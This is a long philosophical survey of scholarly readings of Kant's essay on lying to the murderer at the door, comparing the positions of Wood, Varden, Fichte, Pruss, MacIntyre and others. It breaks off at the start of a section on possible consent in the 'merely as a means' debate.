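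Wood's account is more convincing about what Kant's principles imply than about what Kant believed. Timmermann thinks Kant's essay on lying conflicts with the Doctrine of Right, where Kant leaves people free to tell each other untruths. If Wood is right that the essay covers only statements others are entitled to rely on, there is no conflict, and a Kantian has a principled reason to treat a witness differently from someone facing a murderer.

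### The sworn witness

Wood is strict about declarations themselves. He suggests replacing the murderer with an unscrupulous prosecutor. You are a witness under oath at your friend's trial for a murder you know he did not commit. The prosecutor asks you a question, and you can foresee that a truthful answer will get your friend convicted. Wood thinks you should tell the truth and live with the consequences, because lying would turn the legal process into a sham. He makes an exception if the process is illegitimate or already a sham.

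Wood asks us to imagine one witness who swears to tell the truth unless he is convinced that a lie will produce a more just outcome, and another who swears to tell the truth unless the case turns out to be similar enough to that of the murderer at the door. A jury would have no reason to believe either of them. Wood aims this argument at Sidgwick, who pointed out that a witness may foresee that his truthful answer, combined with other evidence, will lead the jury to the wrong verdict. Wood suspects Sidgwick of thinking that such a witness might do better to lie, though he admits that Sidgwick never quite says so.

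The argument shows that a witness cannot announce this exception and still be useful to the court. But a witness who keeps it secret may be believed. To condemn him as well, a Kantian has to add that it is wrong to act on a principle that would fail if made public, which Kant says about matters of right in *Perpetual Peace*.

The case also shows what is wrong with Constant's claim that we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it. The judge, the jury and everyone who depends on the courts rely on a witness's answer to the prosecutor, and they still have a claim to honesty even if the prosecutor has lost it. Wood compares this with torture, which is wrong even when the victim is himself a torturer and may be in no position to complain.

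Wood's verdict on the witness is easier to accept than Kant's on the householder. Courts must decide between people who disagree about who is innocent, and a defendant's friends may be certain of his innocence but wrong. Unlike a murderer's victim, a convicted man can often appeal. These reasons are weaker if the witness knows the truth and the penalty is death, and Wood himself calls the predicament "deeply troubling".

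Wood thinks Kant and Constant were mainly concerned with politics. Constant had lived through the French Revolution, when it could be hard to tell the police from murderers and an honest answer might send a friend to the guillotine. Wood finds Constant's position understandable, but thinks politicians who allow themselves to lie for good ends do far more harm than honest ones. His examples include Lyndon Johnson's lies to the Senate about the Gulf of Tonkin, which helped bring about the Vietnam War, and the claims American and British officials made before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

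These examples support a strict rule for people in office, but the householder holds no office. Wood also allows people to lie when the legal process is a sham, which concedes much of Constant's position, since many of the revolutionary trials were shams.

### Deception and the united will

Two German philosophers, Hans Wagner and Otfried Höffe, had already read the essay as a work on rights. According to Timmermann, Höffe denied that the essay contains any "dubious rigorism", because Kant sets the ethical question aside. Later writers have used the Doctrine of Right to explain how a lie can wrong humanity even when it wrongs nobody in particular.

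Jacob Weinrib (2008) bases his explanation on Kant's theory of the state. Kant thinks that people can respect each other's freedom only under common laws, so they have a duty to leave the state of nature, a condition without public authority. These laws get their authority from the united will of the people. As Nisenbaum (2025) sets out Weinrib's argument in *Getting at the Root of Evil*, people cannot have a united will if each is entitled to say one thing and mean another. When one person deceives another, the choices they seem to make together are not really joint. A right to lie would therefore be a right to undermine the united will, which is the source of all rights.

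Nisenbaum objects that the murderer is already attacking this lawful condition. By setting out to kill an innocent person, he shows that he is willing to destroy what truthfulness is meant to protect, and Kant does not address this. She considers the reply that only the state may enforce people's rights, so the householder must not enforce them himself. But if the householder tells the truth for that reason, the murderer still uses his honesty to kill someone.

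Weinrib's argument is also better at ruling out a general right to deceive than a narrow one. Citizens could all agree to a law that permits telling untruths to anyone who is extorting information in order to kill. They could still trust each other in everything they do together, and the law would expose only would-be murderers to deception. Kant would reply that a law with an exception is uncertain and useless, but this was already a weak step in his argument against Constant.

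### Murderers and Nazi officers

Varden (2010), in *Kant and Lying to the Murderer at the Door*, argues that Kant's essay is mainly about how a court should treat someone who has lied, or told the truth, to a would-be criminal. On her reading, most lies do not violate anyone's rights, because words alone cannot take anything away from a listener. The two exceptions are defamation, which deprives a person of a good name, and lies in contractual negotiations, which obtain something without real consent. The householder's lie does neither, so it does not wrong the murderer, who wrongs the householder by threatening him.

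Varden accepts Kant's claim that the householder still does wrong "in general", because people cannot deal rightfully with each other if they cannot trust what others say. But she thinks a court may punish this kind of wrong, taken by itself, only when someone lies to a public authority or on behalf of one. In her view, an ordinary citizen who lies to a murderer has to answer only for the bad results of the lie.

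Varden argues that a court cannot punish the householder for telling the truth. Otherwise, anyone who ran into a stranger's house could legally oblige the stranger to lie to a dangerous man. A householder who chooses to lie shares the responsibility if the lie leads the murderer to the victim. She compares him to someone who gives a traveller false directions. If the traveller ends up in an unsafe neighbourhood and is robbed, the liar is partly responsible, although he did not foresee the robbery.

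Varden then considers what happens if the friend has asked the householder to lie for him.

| What the householder does | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| He promises to lie without meaning it, then tells the murderer the truth | The householder is an accomplice |
| He means his promise, but is too frightened to keep it | The friend took that risk, and a court should not punish the householder |
| He lies as agreed, but the friend runs out and the murderer catches him | The friend took that risk too |

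These distinctions make Kant's rule about responsibility less harsh, but Kant does not draw them. The comparison with the traveller is also unfair to the householder. A court could reasonably treat the two cases differently, because someone who misdirects a traveller puts him in danger for no good reason, while the householder is trying to save his friend from a danger that already exists.

On Varden's account, citizens must not lie to public officials. This raises a further problem when a Nazi officer looking for Jews claims to represent the state. Varden replies that the Nazi regime was not a public authority. In Kant's view, a government has authority only if it secures the freedom of everyone under its laws. He calls a condition with law and power but no freedom despotism, and one with power but neither law nor freedom barbarism (7:330–331). Varden thinks Nazi Germany was at best a despotism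 and is better described as barbarism. People therefore had no duty of right to tell its officers the truth. In the occupied countries, the rightful government was still the one that had existed before the invasion.

She still thinks that people who resisted the Nazis by force suffered a moral loss, because they had to act in ways inconsistent with rightful relations between people, even though they did not wrong the Nazis. She suggests that this helps explain why many of them later had depression and other psychological problems. This explanation is speculative, since fear and violence can cause lasting distress in people who have done nothing wrong.

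Varden gives the right answer about the Nazis, but it is hard to say which other governments her argument covers. She points out that the regime denied rights to large groups of people. But Kant thought subjects had to obey many states that did the same, including his own Prussia, where many peasants were still serfs. If denying rights to a large group is enough to destroy a government's authority, few governments of Kant's time had any. If only barbarism is enough, someone hiding a runaway serf might have had to tell the truth to officials who came looking for the serf.

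### Lying as a form of defence

A legal reading can also lead to a right to lie. Stewart (2019), in *A Juridical Right to Lie*, argues that Kant's theory of right contains a conflict between an unconditional duty not to lie and an unconditional duty to obey the law of the state. A householder who told the murderer the truth would break the law by becoming an accomplice to a crime. Both duties rest on the requirement not to act inconsistently with the possibility of rightful relations, so Stewart thinks the theory must have a way to resolve the conflict. He resolves it by treating the lie like force used to defend oneself or someone else. Varden reports that David Sussman also defends lying in self-defence from within the Doctrine of Right.

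Varden and Korsgaard both deny that the truthful householder is an accomplice, and a court might well excuse a man who spoke because someone was threatening to kill him. If so, the conflict that Stewart describes may not arise. The comparison with force could still hold, since Korsgaard suggests it in her later paper without relying on any such conflict. Kant could answer that force affects only the murderer, while a lie damages the trust on which everyone's rights depend, but his argument from contract does not show that lying to a murderer damages that trust.

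Mertens (2016), in *On Kant's Duty to Speak the Truth*, thinks Kant's position is beyond rescue but reveals something about his philosophy of law. On his account, truthfulness is a strict legal duty for Kant because a state under law cannot exist without it. Not even the right to life has this status. Mertens finds evidence for this in Kant's rejection of the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria's arguments against the death penalty. When people enter a state, their innate right to freedom becomes a set of legal rights, and the right to life is only one of them.

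If Mertens is right, the legal reading explains why Kant put truthfulness before the friend's life, but it does not make that priority easier to accept. People need a state partly to protect them from murderers, so it would be strange if the duty that makes the state possible required them to help a murderer.

### Three senses of "lie"

Mahon (2009), in *The Truth About Kant On Lies*, finds three senses of "lie" in Kant's moral philosophy. The ethical sense is the broadest and includes lies to oneself. The juristic sense is the narrowest and includes only lies that harm particular other people. The sense that belongs to right falls between them and covers all lies told to others, including lies to people bent on harming the innocent.

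An untruth can therefore be a lie as a matter of right without being one in the jurists' sense. Kant says this of the householder's untruth (8:426). The distinction also creates a difficulty for Wood, who recognises that an untruth can be a lie without wronging anyone in particular, but still requires it to be a declaration in his restricted sense. Mahon's classification requires only that the householder lies to another person.

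In *Kant and the perfect duty to others not to lie*, Mahon denies that Kant's arguments establish a duty never to lie to anyone, because they do not rule out lies to people who have agreed to be lied to without knowing which lies they will hear. For example, a woman might tell her friends that they may mislead her about their plans for her birthday. Korsgaard would say that she has agreed only to remain uninformed, but that seems wrong if she knows that they will say untrue things and is looking forward to the surprise. This exception does not change Kant's verdict that the householder may not lie to the murderer, because the murderer has not agreed to be lied to.

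### When the presumption of truthfulness lapses

Shiffrin (2014), in *Speech Matters*, develops her own theory of lying without relying on Kant's vocabulary. She thinks a lie is distinctively wrong because the liar misuses the reliable ways people have of telling each other what they think, not because the lie deceives. This misuse endangers everything that depends on reliable communication, including things that morality requires us to do together. Her account resembles Kant's argument that a lie is a wrong to humanity, but it applies to communication generally, not just to contracts.

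We normally presume that people are speaking truthfully. Shiffrin argues that this presumption lapses in what she calls a "justified suspended context", where there is a good moral reason to set it aside. She thinks the murderer's question about his victim creates such a context, so the householder may give him an untrue answer. But the householder must still be truthful about other matters, such as the penalty for murder or the murderer's own legal situation, even if a lie about them would frighten the murderer away.

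This distinction produces some odd results. Saying that the friend has left and exaggerating the punishment for murder may save the same life, and the murderer has no better claim to the truth about the punishment than about the friend. A possible defence is that we need some way to reason even with people who are doing wrong. Enemies can negotiate a truce only if they can believe some of what the other side says, and a warning about the law is useless if criminals expect warnings to be false. That is a good reason for the police and the courts to tell criminals the truth about the law, but it seems a weak reason to forbid a single untruth by a man whose friend is about to die.

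The table compares the verdicts on the householder's lie. For Weinrib and Mahon, it gives what they take Kant's view to be.

| Author | May the householder lie? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | Almost always | The murderer can rarely demand a declaration |
| Weinrib | No | A right to deceive is incompatible with a united will |
| Varden | It is wrong in general, but he does not wrong the murderer | Rightful relations depend on trust |
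| Stewart | Yes | The lie is like force in defence of another person |
| Mahon | No | Lies to people who mean to harm the innocent are still lies |
| Shiffrin | Yes, about where his friend is | The presumption of truthfulness has lapsed on that subject |

### Why the legal readings leave the ethical ban in place

Even if the essay is only about law, Kant is no less strict, for two reasons that Timmermann gives in reply to Höffe. First, a lie that is impermissible as a matter of right is morally impermissible overall. Second, in the footnote where Kant sets ethics aside, he says that untruthfulness also violates a duty to oneself, which shows that he is just as strict in ethics.

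The first reason is that for Kant, as Wood himself accepts, every duty of right also gives rise to an ethical duty, because ethics requires us to respect other people's rights. A householder who breached a duty of right by lying would therefore also be acting unethically. This refutes the view that Kant condemned the lie legally but left us free to tell it, though it does not affect Wood's claim that the householder breaches no duty of right.

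Höffe also appeals to a right of necessity. Kant's example is a shipwrecked man who saves himself by pushing someone else off a plank that can carry only one of them (6:235). No punishment could deter him, because none would be worse than the death he already faces. Kant concludes that the man has done wrong but that no court can punish him. Timmermann points out that such a right removes only the punishment, and that the essay is not about whether to punish lying as such. The right would not make the householder's lie permissible.

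The second reason also applies to Varden. She shows that people who hid Jews had no duty of right to tell Nazi officers the truth. But the duty not to lie in the Doctrine of Virtue does not depend on who is asking or on whether a state exists. According to that book, a woman who lied to a Nazi officer to save a family still violated a duty to herself. Varden limits her argument to right, so she does not challenge this conclusion, which many readers will find as hard to accept as the one she rejects.

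### Whether Kant exaggerated

Wood (2007), in *Lies*, a chapter of *Kantian Ethics*, does try to deal with the ethical ban. Kant treats lying as a violation of a duty to oneself, and Wood proposes that we read some of what he says about this as "warranted rhetorical exaggeration". Wood thinks that any moral rule simple enough to be useful has exceptions, but that people who insist on them are usually trying to excuse themselves, while people who deny them are usually trying to prevent wrongdoing. Kant did not want children to learn that some lies are necessary, because they would soon treat the smallest excuse as a necessity. Wood thinks people in power are even more likely to do this. He says we can be certain that a government that defends torture by imagining a ticking bomb will also torture prisoners when there is no bomb.

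Timmermann replies that if Kant believed the ban had exceptions but said that it had none, he lied to prevent other people from lying. In an essay of 1796, Kant says that a person lies if he presents something as certain when he knows that he is not certain of it.

An obvious exaggeration isn't dishonest, because it deceives nobody, but the kind that Wood describes works best on people who believe it. A child who suspects that the rule has exceptions will look for them. Kant also made his strictest statements in a systematic treatise, where he argued for them and had no obvious reason to overstate his view. He could still have broken his own rule by exaggerating. But if the exaggeration was warranted, then it is sometimes right to tell an untruth for a really good end, which Kant denies in the passage that Wood is trying to soften.

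Wood's remarks about excuses are plausible whether or not Kant exaggerated. They give us a reason to be suspicious when a politician, or anyone else, claims that a lie is justified. But they do not show that lying is never justified, and a householder facing an armed man has not invented the emergency to excuse himself.

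## Philosophers who defend the ban on lying without exceptions

A few philosophers accept Kant's position on lying. Prokob (2019) argues in *Pourquoi être sincère?* that Kant is right, and remarks that authors who really defend him are rare. Julius Ebbinghaus and Georg Geismann defended Kant's 1797 essay in the twentieth century. Timmermann says that few people have attempted this, "and with not much success".

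Philosophers more often attribute the strict view to Kant without sharing it.

| Philosopher | Did Kant forbid the lie to the murderer? | Was he right? |
|---|---|---|
| Timmermann | Yes | His legal argument fails, and the ethical one needs separate study |
| Keil | Yes | No |
| MacIntyre | Yes, and his principles imply it | No |
| Ebbinghaus | Yes | Yes |
| Prokob | Yes | Yes |

Some Kantians who want to permit the lie suggest that the duty to help a person in dire need can outweigh the duty not to lie. MacIntyre replies that Kant's ethics provides no way to weigh a lie against a life, so anyone who claims to weigh them is making an arbitrary choice. On his reading of Kant, it also makes no difference if the victim is a friend, because a friend with a good will would not want the householder to lie for him. If MacIntyre is right, a Kantian must either defend Kant's verdict or say which of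 his premises is false.

### Ebbinghaus and the state of nature

Ebbinghaus discussed the essay with Paton by letter in the 1950s and then wrote an article about it. Geismann and Hariolf Oberer, a pupil of Ebbinghaus, reprinted the letters and the article in 1986. Paton had appealed to Kant's early lectures, which permit some lies told under threat. According to Prokob, Ebbinghaus granted that Kant may have taught this, but argued that it did not fit Kant's later theory of law.

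Earlier philosophers had usually explained the social contract as a way for people to coordinate their pursuit of happiness. Someone who expected to be happier on his own could sensibly refuse to join, and the state would then be mere force to him. Kant took happiness out of the argument. He held that everyone has a duty to leave the state of nature, whatever they want, and he treated the contract as an idea for judging laws, not as a historical event.

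When Kant still thought of a criminal attack as a return to the state of nature, he could allow the victim to lie in self-defence. In his mature view, the duty to live under common laws always holds, and a criminal's attack cannot suspend it. Ebbinghaus concludes that anyone who claims a right to lie leaves lawless force as the only conceivable way to make people's freedoms compatible.

This explains why Kant changed his mind better than Paton's appeal to bad temper and old age does. As a defence of the verdict, however, it would also rule out using force against an attacker. Kant allows such force, and nobody thinks that a man who fights off a murderer has returned to the state of nature. Ebbinghaus needs to explain why a defensive lie is different from a defensive blow. He could say that law depends on agreement and agreement depends on truthful speech, but this repeats Kant's argument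 from contract and gives us little reason to think that a lie to a murderer weakens anyone else's agreements.

Ebbinghaus and Hans Wagner paid little attention to the friend. Ebbinghaus thought that a philosophical discussion had to leave out what happens to the two men, because the only question is whether a permission to lie would destroy the principle of right. But a rule that is supposed to hold in every case must hold in this one too, and Kant thought the case worth answering. Oberer accused the critics of mistaking their feelings for arguments, but they also have arguments, such as the comparison between lying and defensive force.

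Geismann returned to the essay in 1988 and 2010 and, like Ebbinghaus, treated the ban as a legal one. Timmermann says both men defended the essay against "friendly amendments" as well as hostile attacks, so they would presumably refuse the help Korsgaard and Wood offer.

### Truthfulness and democracy

Prokob thinks Ebbinghaus and his allies argue more coherently than Kant's critics. But he complains that they do not explain how to deal with the officials of a systematically unjust state, which is what the critics mostly want to know.

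Prokob's own defence is political. He reads Kant's essay as one public intellectual's reply to another about how people should behave in politics. Kant could not have foreseen the totalitarian states of the twentieth century, but Prokob thinks he identified the willingness to compromise on evident truths, even for the sake of ideals, as the attitude that produces them. In Prokob's view, democracy depends on people admitting what seems to be true, however they feel about it, and this has become more urgent since the rise of "post-truth" politics.

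He also sees a sound point behind Kant's claim that a liar is legally responsible for whatever follows from the lie, though he calls the claim itself a sophism. In his view, nobody can give a general rule for reliably bringing about a particular result, so a maxim of lying to prevent crimes can never be more than prudent advice.

Prokob's political argument gives citizens and politicians a good reason to be honest with each other and with themselves, but it does not clearly apply to someone who hides a family from the secret police. She knows what is true, and she is lying to people who want the truth only so that they can kill. The argument that we cannot be certain of a lie's results is also weaker than it looks. We cannot be certain that calling an ambulance will save anyone, but we know it usually helps, and we would blame someone who did not call one.

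### From the inner lie to the outer lie

A 2023 defence of Kant sets the essay aside and starts from the Doctrine of Virtue. It treats lying as a special case that needs its own explanation, because Kant was not equally strict about every duty. He allowed violence in some circumstances, for example. The explanation starts from the inner lie, in which people deceive themselves about why they are acting.

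1. Virtue shows itself in truthful, consistent reasoning and in holding firmly to principles.
2. A person who lies to himself about his motives cannot reason in this way.
3. So every inner lie undermines virtue, however good its purpose.
4. People are prone to deceive themselves about their motives, and they cannot reliably tell when they are doing it.
5. So a person who lies to others cannot trust his own assurance that he is honest with himself.
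6. So people must never lie to others either.

The first three steps explain why Kant treats lying as a threat to personhood. For Kant, a person in the full sense is a free being who can act on moral principles, and someone who falsifies his own reasons loses the ability to do so. Lying to oneself for a good cause would destroy the morality it was meant to preserve. But the liar loses his dignity only in his own eyes, and other people gain no right to treat him with disrespect.

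The remaining steps are a reply to an old proposal. The sixteenth-century theologian Navarrus distinguished between outward and inward lying, which let Christians say that a person could tell other people a falsehood without lying to God. Many people today similarly think that the householder deceives the murderer but remains honest with himself and acts from a good motive.

Kant rejects this because he doubts that we know our own motives. We have no reliable inner perception of ourselves, so we learn what we are like mainly from what we do. A man who has just told a lie knows only that he is a liar. He may think he lied to save his friend when he was actually afraid. Kant also holds that people have a propensity to put self-love first while pretending to themselves that they are doing their duty. Someone who takes a pen home from the office, for example, tells himself that everybody does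 it. Because this habit is so hard to break once formed, Kant thinks we should never give ourselves an opportunity to practise it.

The argument about the inner lie is plausible but exaggerates what a single lie can do. Kant himself writes that virtue is always making progress but always starts again from the beginning (6:409). If so, a man who has deceived himself once can also start again, and his capacity for virtue has survived.

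The step from the inner lie to the outer lie is much weaker. In Kant's version of the case, the murderer is threatening the householder, so the householder is safer telling the truth. If we should suspect that a man who lied did so out of fear, we should be at least as suspicious of a man who gave up his friend and says he did it out of duty. Kant admits that we can never be certain that any action was done purely from duty (4:407). Our ignorance of our motives is therefore a reason to distrust ourselves whatever we do, and gives us no particular reason to tell the truth.

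People who use violence also deceive themselves about their motives. A man who kills an attacker may tell himself that he had no choice when really he was enraged. If Kant can permit defensive violence despite this danger, the danger alone cannot be a reason to forbid every defensive lie. Truthfulness was supposed to be special because of its connection with honest reasoning, but that connection holds for lies to oneself, and a householder can lie to a murderer without believing the lie.

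A person who knows that he deceives himself with excuses may sensibly decide never to consider exceptions, as a recovering alcoholic may decide never to have even one drink. But the alcoholic makes this rule for his own good and lives with the consequences himself, whereas the friend is the one who suffers when the householder tells the truth to protect his own character.

The defence ends with the modest claim that Kant's view deserves a place among the views that people consider reasonable in a society with many moral outlooks. We can accept this without agreeing with Kant, since reasonable people hold many false beliefs. The argument shows that a householder who refuses to lie to a murderer need not be a fanatic, but it does not show that lying in this case would be wrong.

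### Fichte's third answer

In his *System of Ethics* (1798), Fichte also forbade lying to the murderer, but he did not want the householder to reveal where the victim is. The householder should say that he owes the man no answer, and that the man seems to have an evil intention and should give it up of his own free will. He should add that he will otherwise defend the victim at the risk of his own life. Nisenbaum offers a qualified defence of this reply.

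Fichte suspects that philosophers who see no alternative to lying are afraid for themselves. They object that the murderer will attack a householder who refuses to tell him where the victim is. Fichte answers that the householder's life is worth no more than the victim's, and that a bold refusal may startle the murderer so much that he calms down and becomes willing to negotiate.

Fichte bans lying for a different reason than Kant does. He thinks morality aims at a world in which all rational beings act freely and out of love for the good. People can carry out their intentions only if their beliefs are accurate, so we must not deceive them and should even correct mistakes we notice. This applies to enemies too, because we may never give up hope that they will improve. Fichte traces evil to a lazy failure to reflect on what one is doing. A successful lie leaves the murderer as unreflective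 as before, but challenging him, which Nisenbaum describes as a summons, may make him think.

She imagines that the murderer is furious because the victim has not repaid him a large sum. The householder's example might help the murderer see that killing the man will not recover the money, and he might propose a repayment plan instead.

Fichte's reply is better than Kant's in one way, since the householder does not help the murderer. But it works best on people like this creditor, who have a grievance and can listen to reason. Nisenbaum concedes that it may seem "hopelessly naïve" when the man at the door is a Nazi officer. Fichte relied on faith in a moral world order, in which no right action is wasted. For readers who don't share this faith, Nisenbaum turns to Hannah Arendt, the political theorist who reported on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, one of the organisers of the Holocaust. Arendt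 was struck by his inability to think, and came to suspect that thoughtlessness and evil are connected. If they are, Nisenbaum argues, only a summons attacks evil at its source, even if it often fails.

She does not claim to have proved this diagnosis. Even if it is correct, reforming the murderer is not the householder's only concern. He could lie now and call on the man to reflect once his friend is safe, although the man might be less receptive to someone who had just deceived him. And a conversation on a doorstep could not have cured Eichmann's habit of obedience.

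### When refusing gives the answer

Refusing to answer may betray the friend, as Augustine recognised. If honest people say "no" when nobody is hiding in their house and refuse to answer only when somebody is, a refusal means "yes". Nisenbaum does not discuss this difficulty.

One solution is for honest people to refuse to answer every time, whether or not they are hiding anyone, so that the murderer learns nothing from a refusal. But this works only if he knows that the householder follows this policy. Even then, an armed man who gets no answer can search the house, whereas a convincing lie might send him away.

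The other solution is to resist, as Fichte recommends. MacIntyre thinks Kant would allow the householder to distract the murderer, trip him up, knock him down, or provoke him into attacking the householder instead. If any of these is likely to work, the householder has no need to lie, but if he is weak or outnumbered, he and his friend will probably both die. Kant stipulates that the householder cannot refuse to answer, but a threat of death does not force anyone to speak. Firmus, the bishop in Augustine's story, stayed silent under torture. A defender of the ban can therefore tell the householder to die rather than answer. This advice is admirable, and it removes the suspicion that the householder is saving himself, but it may not help the person he is hiding.

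It is also unclear whether Fichte's ban is absolute in the *System of Ethics*. According to Nisenbaum, Fichte seems to suggest that truthfulness is absolute only against considerations of personal advantage, so if it conflicts with the duty to preserve life, we might have to decide which duty matters more. Fichte thinks the two duties don't conflict in this case, because the householder can refuse to answer. But they do conflict when refusing gives the friend away and resistance is hopeless, and the book may then leave room for a lie.

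In an essay on the divine governance of the world, also from 1798, Fichte allows no exceptions. He says that we may not lie "even if the world should fall into ruin", but adds that nobody who believes in a moral world order can seriously think that refusing to lie would have this result. His strictest statement therefore depends on the faith that honesty will never lead to disaster, so people without that faith have less reason to accept it.

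### Strict bans outside Kant's ethics

Philosophers and theologians defended an absolute ban on lying long before Kant. According to MacIntyre, they included Augustine, Thomas Aquinas and Pascal, and they looked back to Aristotle, who condemned all lying as disgraceful. Augustine argued that no lie can be just, because God's law is truth and every lie is contrary to truth. In one of his cases, heathens are torturing a Christian's father and promise to stop if the son publicly renounces Christ. Under Augustine's principle, the son may not lie to save his father.

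Aquinas thought it wrong to assert something false even without intending to deceive anybody, because he saw the offence as one against truth itself. MacIntyre finds some secular support for this view in the nature of language. To assert something is to put it forward as true, so anybody who learns to make assertions also learns that they ought to be true. Even habitual liars depend on this rule, because nobody would believe them without it.

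A rule of this kind explains what a liar is doing, but not why breaking it is always morally wrong, since we may sometimes break the rules of a practice for an important enough reason. Augustine's own argument does not have this gap, but it requires his belief in God's law.

Timmermann notes that Augustine also thought some lies less sinful than others, which arguably makes him less strict than Kant. An Augustinian can say that the householder ought not to lie but would commit only a small sin if he did. Many people who admire the householder could accept that verdict, though it is hard to see why he should feel guilty at all.

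Kant's contemporary Adolph Knigge, who wrote a well-known German book on how to deal with people, was just as strict. He wrote in 1788 that there are no necessary lies, although we may keep our thoughts to ourselves. Part of his reason was that every untruth eventually harms somebody. Nobody could know this, and even if it were true, the harm might be much less serious than a murder.

### Lying as treason

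In *Lying, Deception and Kant*, Pruss (2001) offers a reason for the ban that requires neither Kant's theory nor belief in God. When we assert something, we vouch for it and invite the listener to trust us. A liar invites this trust and betrays it in the same act. Pruss therefore regards lying as a kind of treason, and points out that people often despise a traitor even when they benefit from his treason. He thinks lying is worse than breaking a promise made in good faith, because the promise-breaker is no longer asking for trust.

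Pruss uses this comparison to defend Kant against people who think the murderer case refutes him. A Kantian can accept that the lie is forbidden and add that our intuitions about difficult cases are less reliable than a well-supported theory. Pruss does not fully commit to an absolute ban. He discusses the value it would have "if one insists on an absolute such prohibition".

His account also distinguishes lying from other kinds of deception. Suppose a woman running from a murderer reaches a crossroads. She drops her handkerchief and leaves footprints on the left-hand road, then carefully takes the right-hand one. Or suppose she is hiding in bushes from a man with a shotgun and props up her hat on a stick a yard away so that he will aim at it. She intends to deceive her pursuer in both cases, but she has not asked him to trust her. He relies on a generalisation, such as that people have usually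 walked where there are footprints, and he would have no right to feel betrayed.

This helps answer the complaint that absolutists care more about truth than about life. A person who refuses to lie but is willing to lay false trails puts keeping faith first, not truth.

Pruss thinks that Kant cannot draw this distinction, and considers this a more serious objection than the murderer case. If everyone fleeing a murderer laid false trails, murderers would stop following them. A false trail also manipulates the murderer's reasoning, just as a lie does. The Formula of Universal Law and the Formula of Humanity would therefore both forbid the hat on the stick, which almost everyone thinks is permissible.

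Kant did recognise the distinction in his early lectures. He said that a man who packs his luggage so that others will think he is going on a journey has not lied to them, because they have no right to demand a declaration from him. But Pruss's objection concerns what Kant's principles imply, not what Kant believed. It is a good objection to readings on which the formulas forbid all deception. A Kantian could avoid it by appealing to the duty to oneself not to misuse speech, which deceiving someone with a hat on a stick does not violate.

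The comparison with treason is less convincing when the murderer extorts an answer. A traitor betrays people he owes loyalty to, but the householder owes the murderer none. Pruss would reply that the householder creates an obligation by inviting trust, however vicious the other man is. But someone with a sword at his throat hardly seems to be inviting trust. The murderer has demanded an assurance, and he relies on fear at least as much as on the householder's good faith. If he later learned that he had been misled, he could hardly complain that the householder had abused his freely given trust.

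### MacIntyre's rule for aggressors

MacIntyre admires the strict tradition but does not share its view. He agrees with Kant that a moral rule should have no ad hoc exceptions. Any principle that permits a lie to a murderer must therefore be the same as the principle that forbids other lies, or at least never conflict with that principle.

MacIntyre has two objections to the absolute ban on lying. First, people who follow it usually benefit from the coercion and lies of others. In the early eighteenth century, the Quakers who governed Pennsylvania rejected all violence, but they were responsible for the colony's safety, so they hired other people to fight for them. MacIntyre doesn't blame them. He thinks that if such conscientious people could not avoid becoming moral free riders, hardly anyone could.

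The second objection rests on a case from the German occupation of the Netherlands. A Dutch housewife took in her Jewish neighbour's child just before the neighbour was arrested and sent to a death camp. When a Nazi official asked whether all the children in her home were her own, she lied. MacIntyre cannot avoid the judgement that she would have failed in her duty to the child if she had done anything else. He thinks it would even have been her duty to kill the official if nothing else could have protected the child. But killing him would have brought terrible reprisals on the whole community, so a lie was the less harmful defence.

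MacIntyre's rule requires us to be truthful without qualification in all our relationships. It allows us to lie to aggressors only to protect those relationships, and only if no less harmful defence would work. He holds that we must follow this rule whatever the consequences. It would forbid lying to spare a patient bad news or to win an election, but it would permit, and probably require, the householder to lie for his friend, unless he could protect the friend just as well by doing less harm.

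MacIntyre's rule does not account for a victim who is a stranger. He bases the duty to lie on people's responsibility for those who depend on them, such as the child the housewife had promised to look after. A frightened man who runs into a stranger's house has no such relationship with the householder. MacIntyre could say that sheltering the man creates one, but he would then have to explain why the householder should take the man in.

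It is also doubtful whether the rule satisfies Kant's demand. MacIntyre says that the permission to lie is not an exception, because, like the rest of the rule, it is meant to protect truthful relationships. But such a purpose can justify many lies. A government might claim that it has to lie to a hostile power, or to its own citizens about that power, to protect a free society in which people can speak honestly to one another. The requirement that a lie be the least harmful effective defence excludes many such claims, but people have to judge for themselves whether a lie meets it, and Kant distrusted that sort of judgement.

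## What it means to use a person merely as a means

Kantians disagree about lying, but nearly all of them accept that we must never use a person merely as a means. This prohibition is the second half of the Formula of Humanity. Pauline Kleingeld writes in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’* (2020) that opponents of slavery have appealed to it and that it informs the ethical codes for medical research on human beings. But Kant explained it mainly in a few lines about the borrower's false promise. Philosophers have drawn several rival tests from those lines, and these tests give different results in some simple cases.

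Wood is a partial exception to the agreement. Kleingeld quotes his complaint that "far too much" is made of the phrase "merely as a means", which he thinks adds nothing to the command to treat people as ends. She replies that if this were so, Kant would have had no reason to sort his four examples in the *Groundwork* into two pairs. The man who kills himself and the man who borrows money on a false promise to repay it use humanity merely as a means, while the man who neglects his talents and the man who refuses to help others only fail to promote it. All four fail to treat humanity as an end, so the difference between the pairs must come from the phrase Wood dismisses.

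### Using people and failing to respect them

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*, Samuel Kerstein points out that using other people is often harmless. A tourist who asks a stranger for directions uses the stranger's knowledge. But a repairer who lies about a customer's refrigerator to get her to authorise an expensive repair uses her merely as a means. Someone who shows contempt for a colleague, without wanting anything from him, fails to treat him as an end but does not use him. Kant condemns this too, so in his view a person can act wrongly without using anyone merely as a means.

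Using a person is surprisingly hard to define. It takes more than benefiting from someone, since a runner who enjoys a stranger's singing as she passes is not using him. It also takes more than doing something to a person to get what we want. An usher at a concert who pushes a spectator aside to reach a child about to fall from a balcony is not using the spectator. She treats him as an obstacle, and could have reached the child just as well if he had not been there.

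In *How to Treat Persons* (2013), Kerstein says that an agent uses another person if she intentionally does something to or with him in order to achieve her end, and she intends his presence or participation to help achieve it. A pilot who bombs enemy soldiers and foresees that bystanders will die does not use the bystanders, because he does not intend their presence to help achieve his end.

On Kleingeld's definition, we use a person if, in the reasoning behind our action, that person serves to promote our ends. In her example, a woman at a music festival sits down in the dark on a man in a drunken coma, thinking he is a large bag. The woman is not using the man in Kant's sense, because she doesn't know he is there.

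The definitions also seem to differ about whether helping someone counts as using them. Under Kerstein's definition, a doctor who treats a patient to save his life is using him. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher who wrote at length about Kant, found this implausible. Kleingeld denies that a passer-by who resuscitates a collapsed jogger out of duty is using her.

### Possible consent

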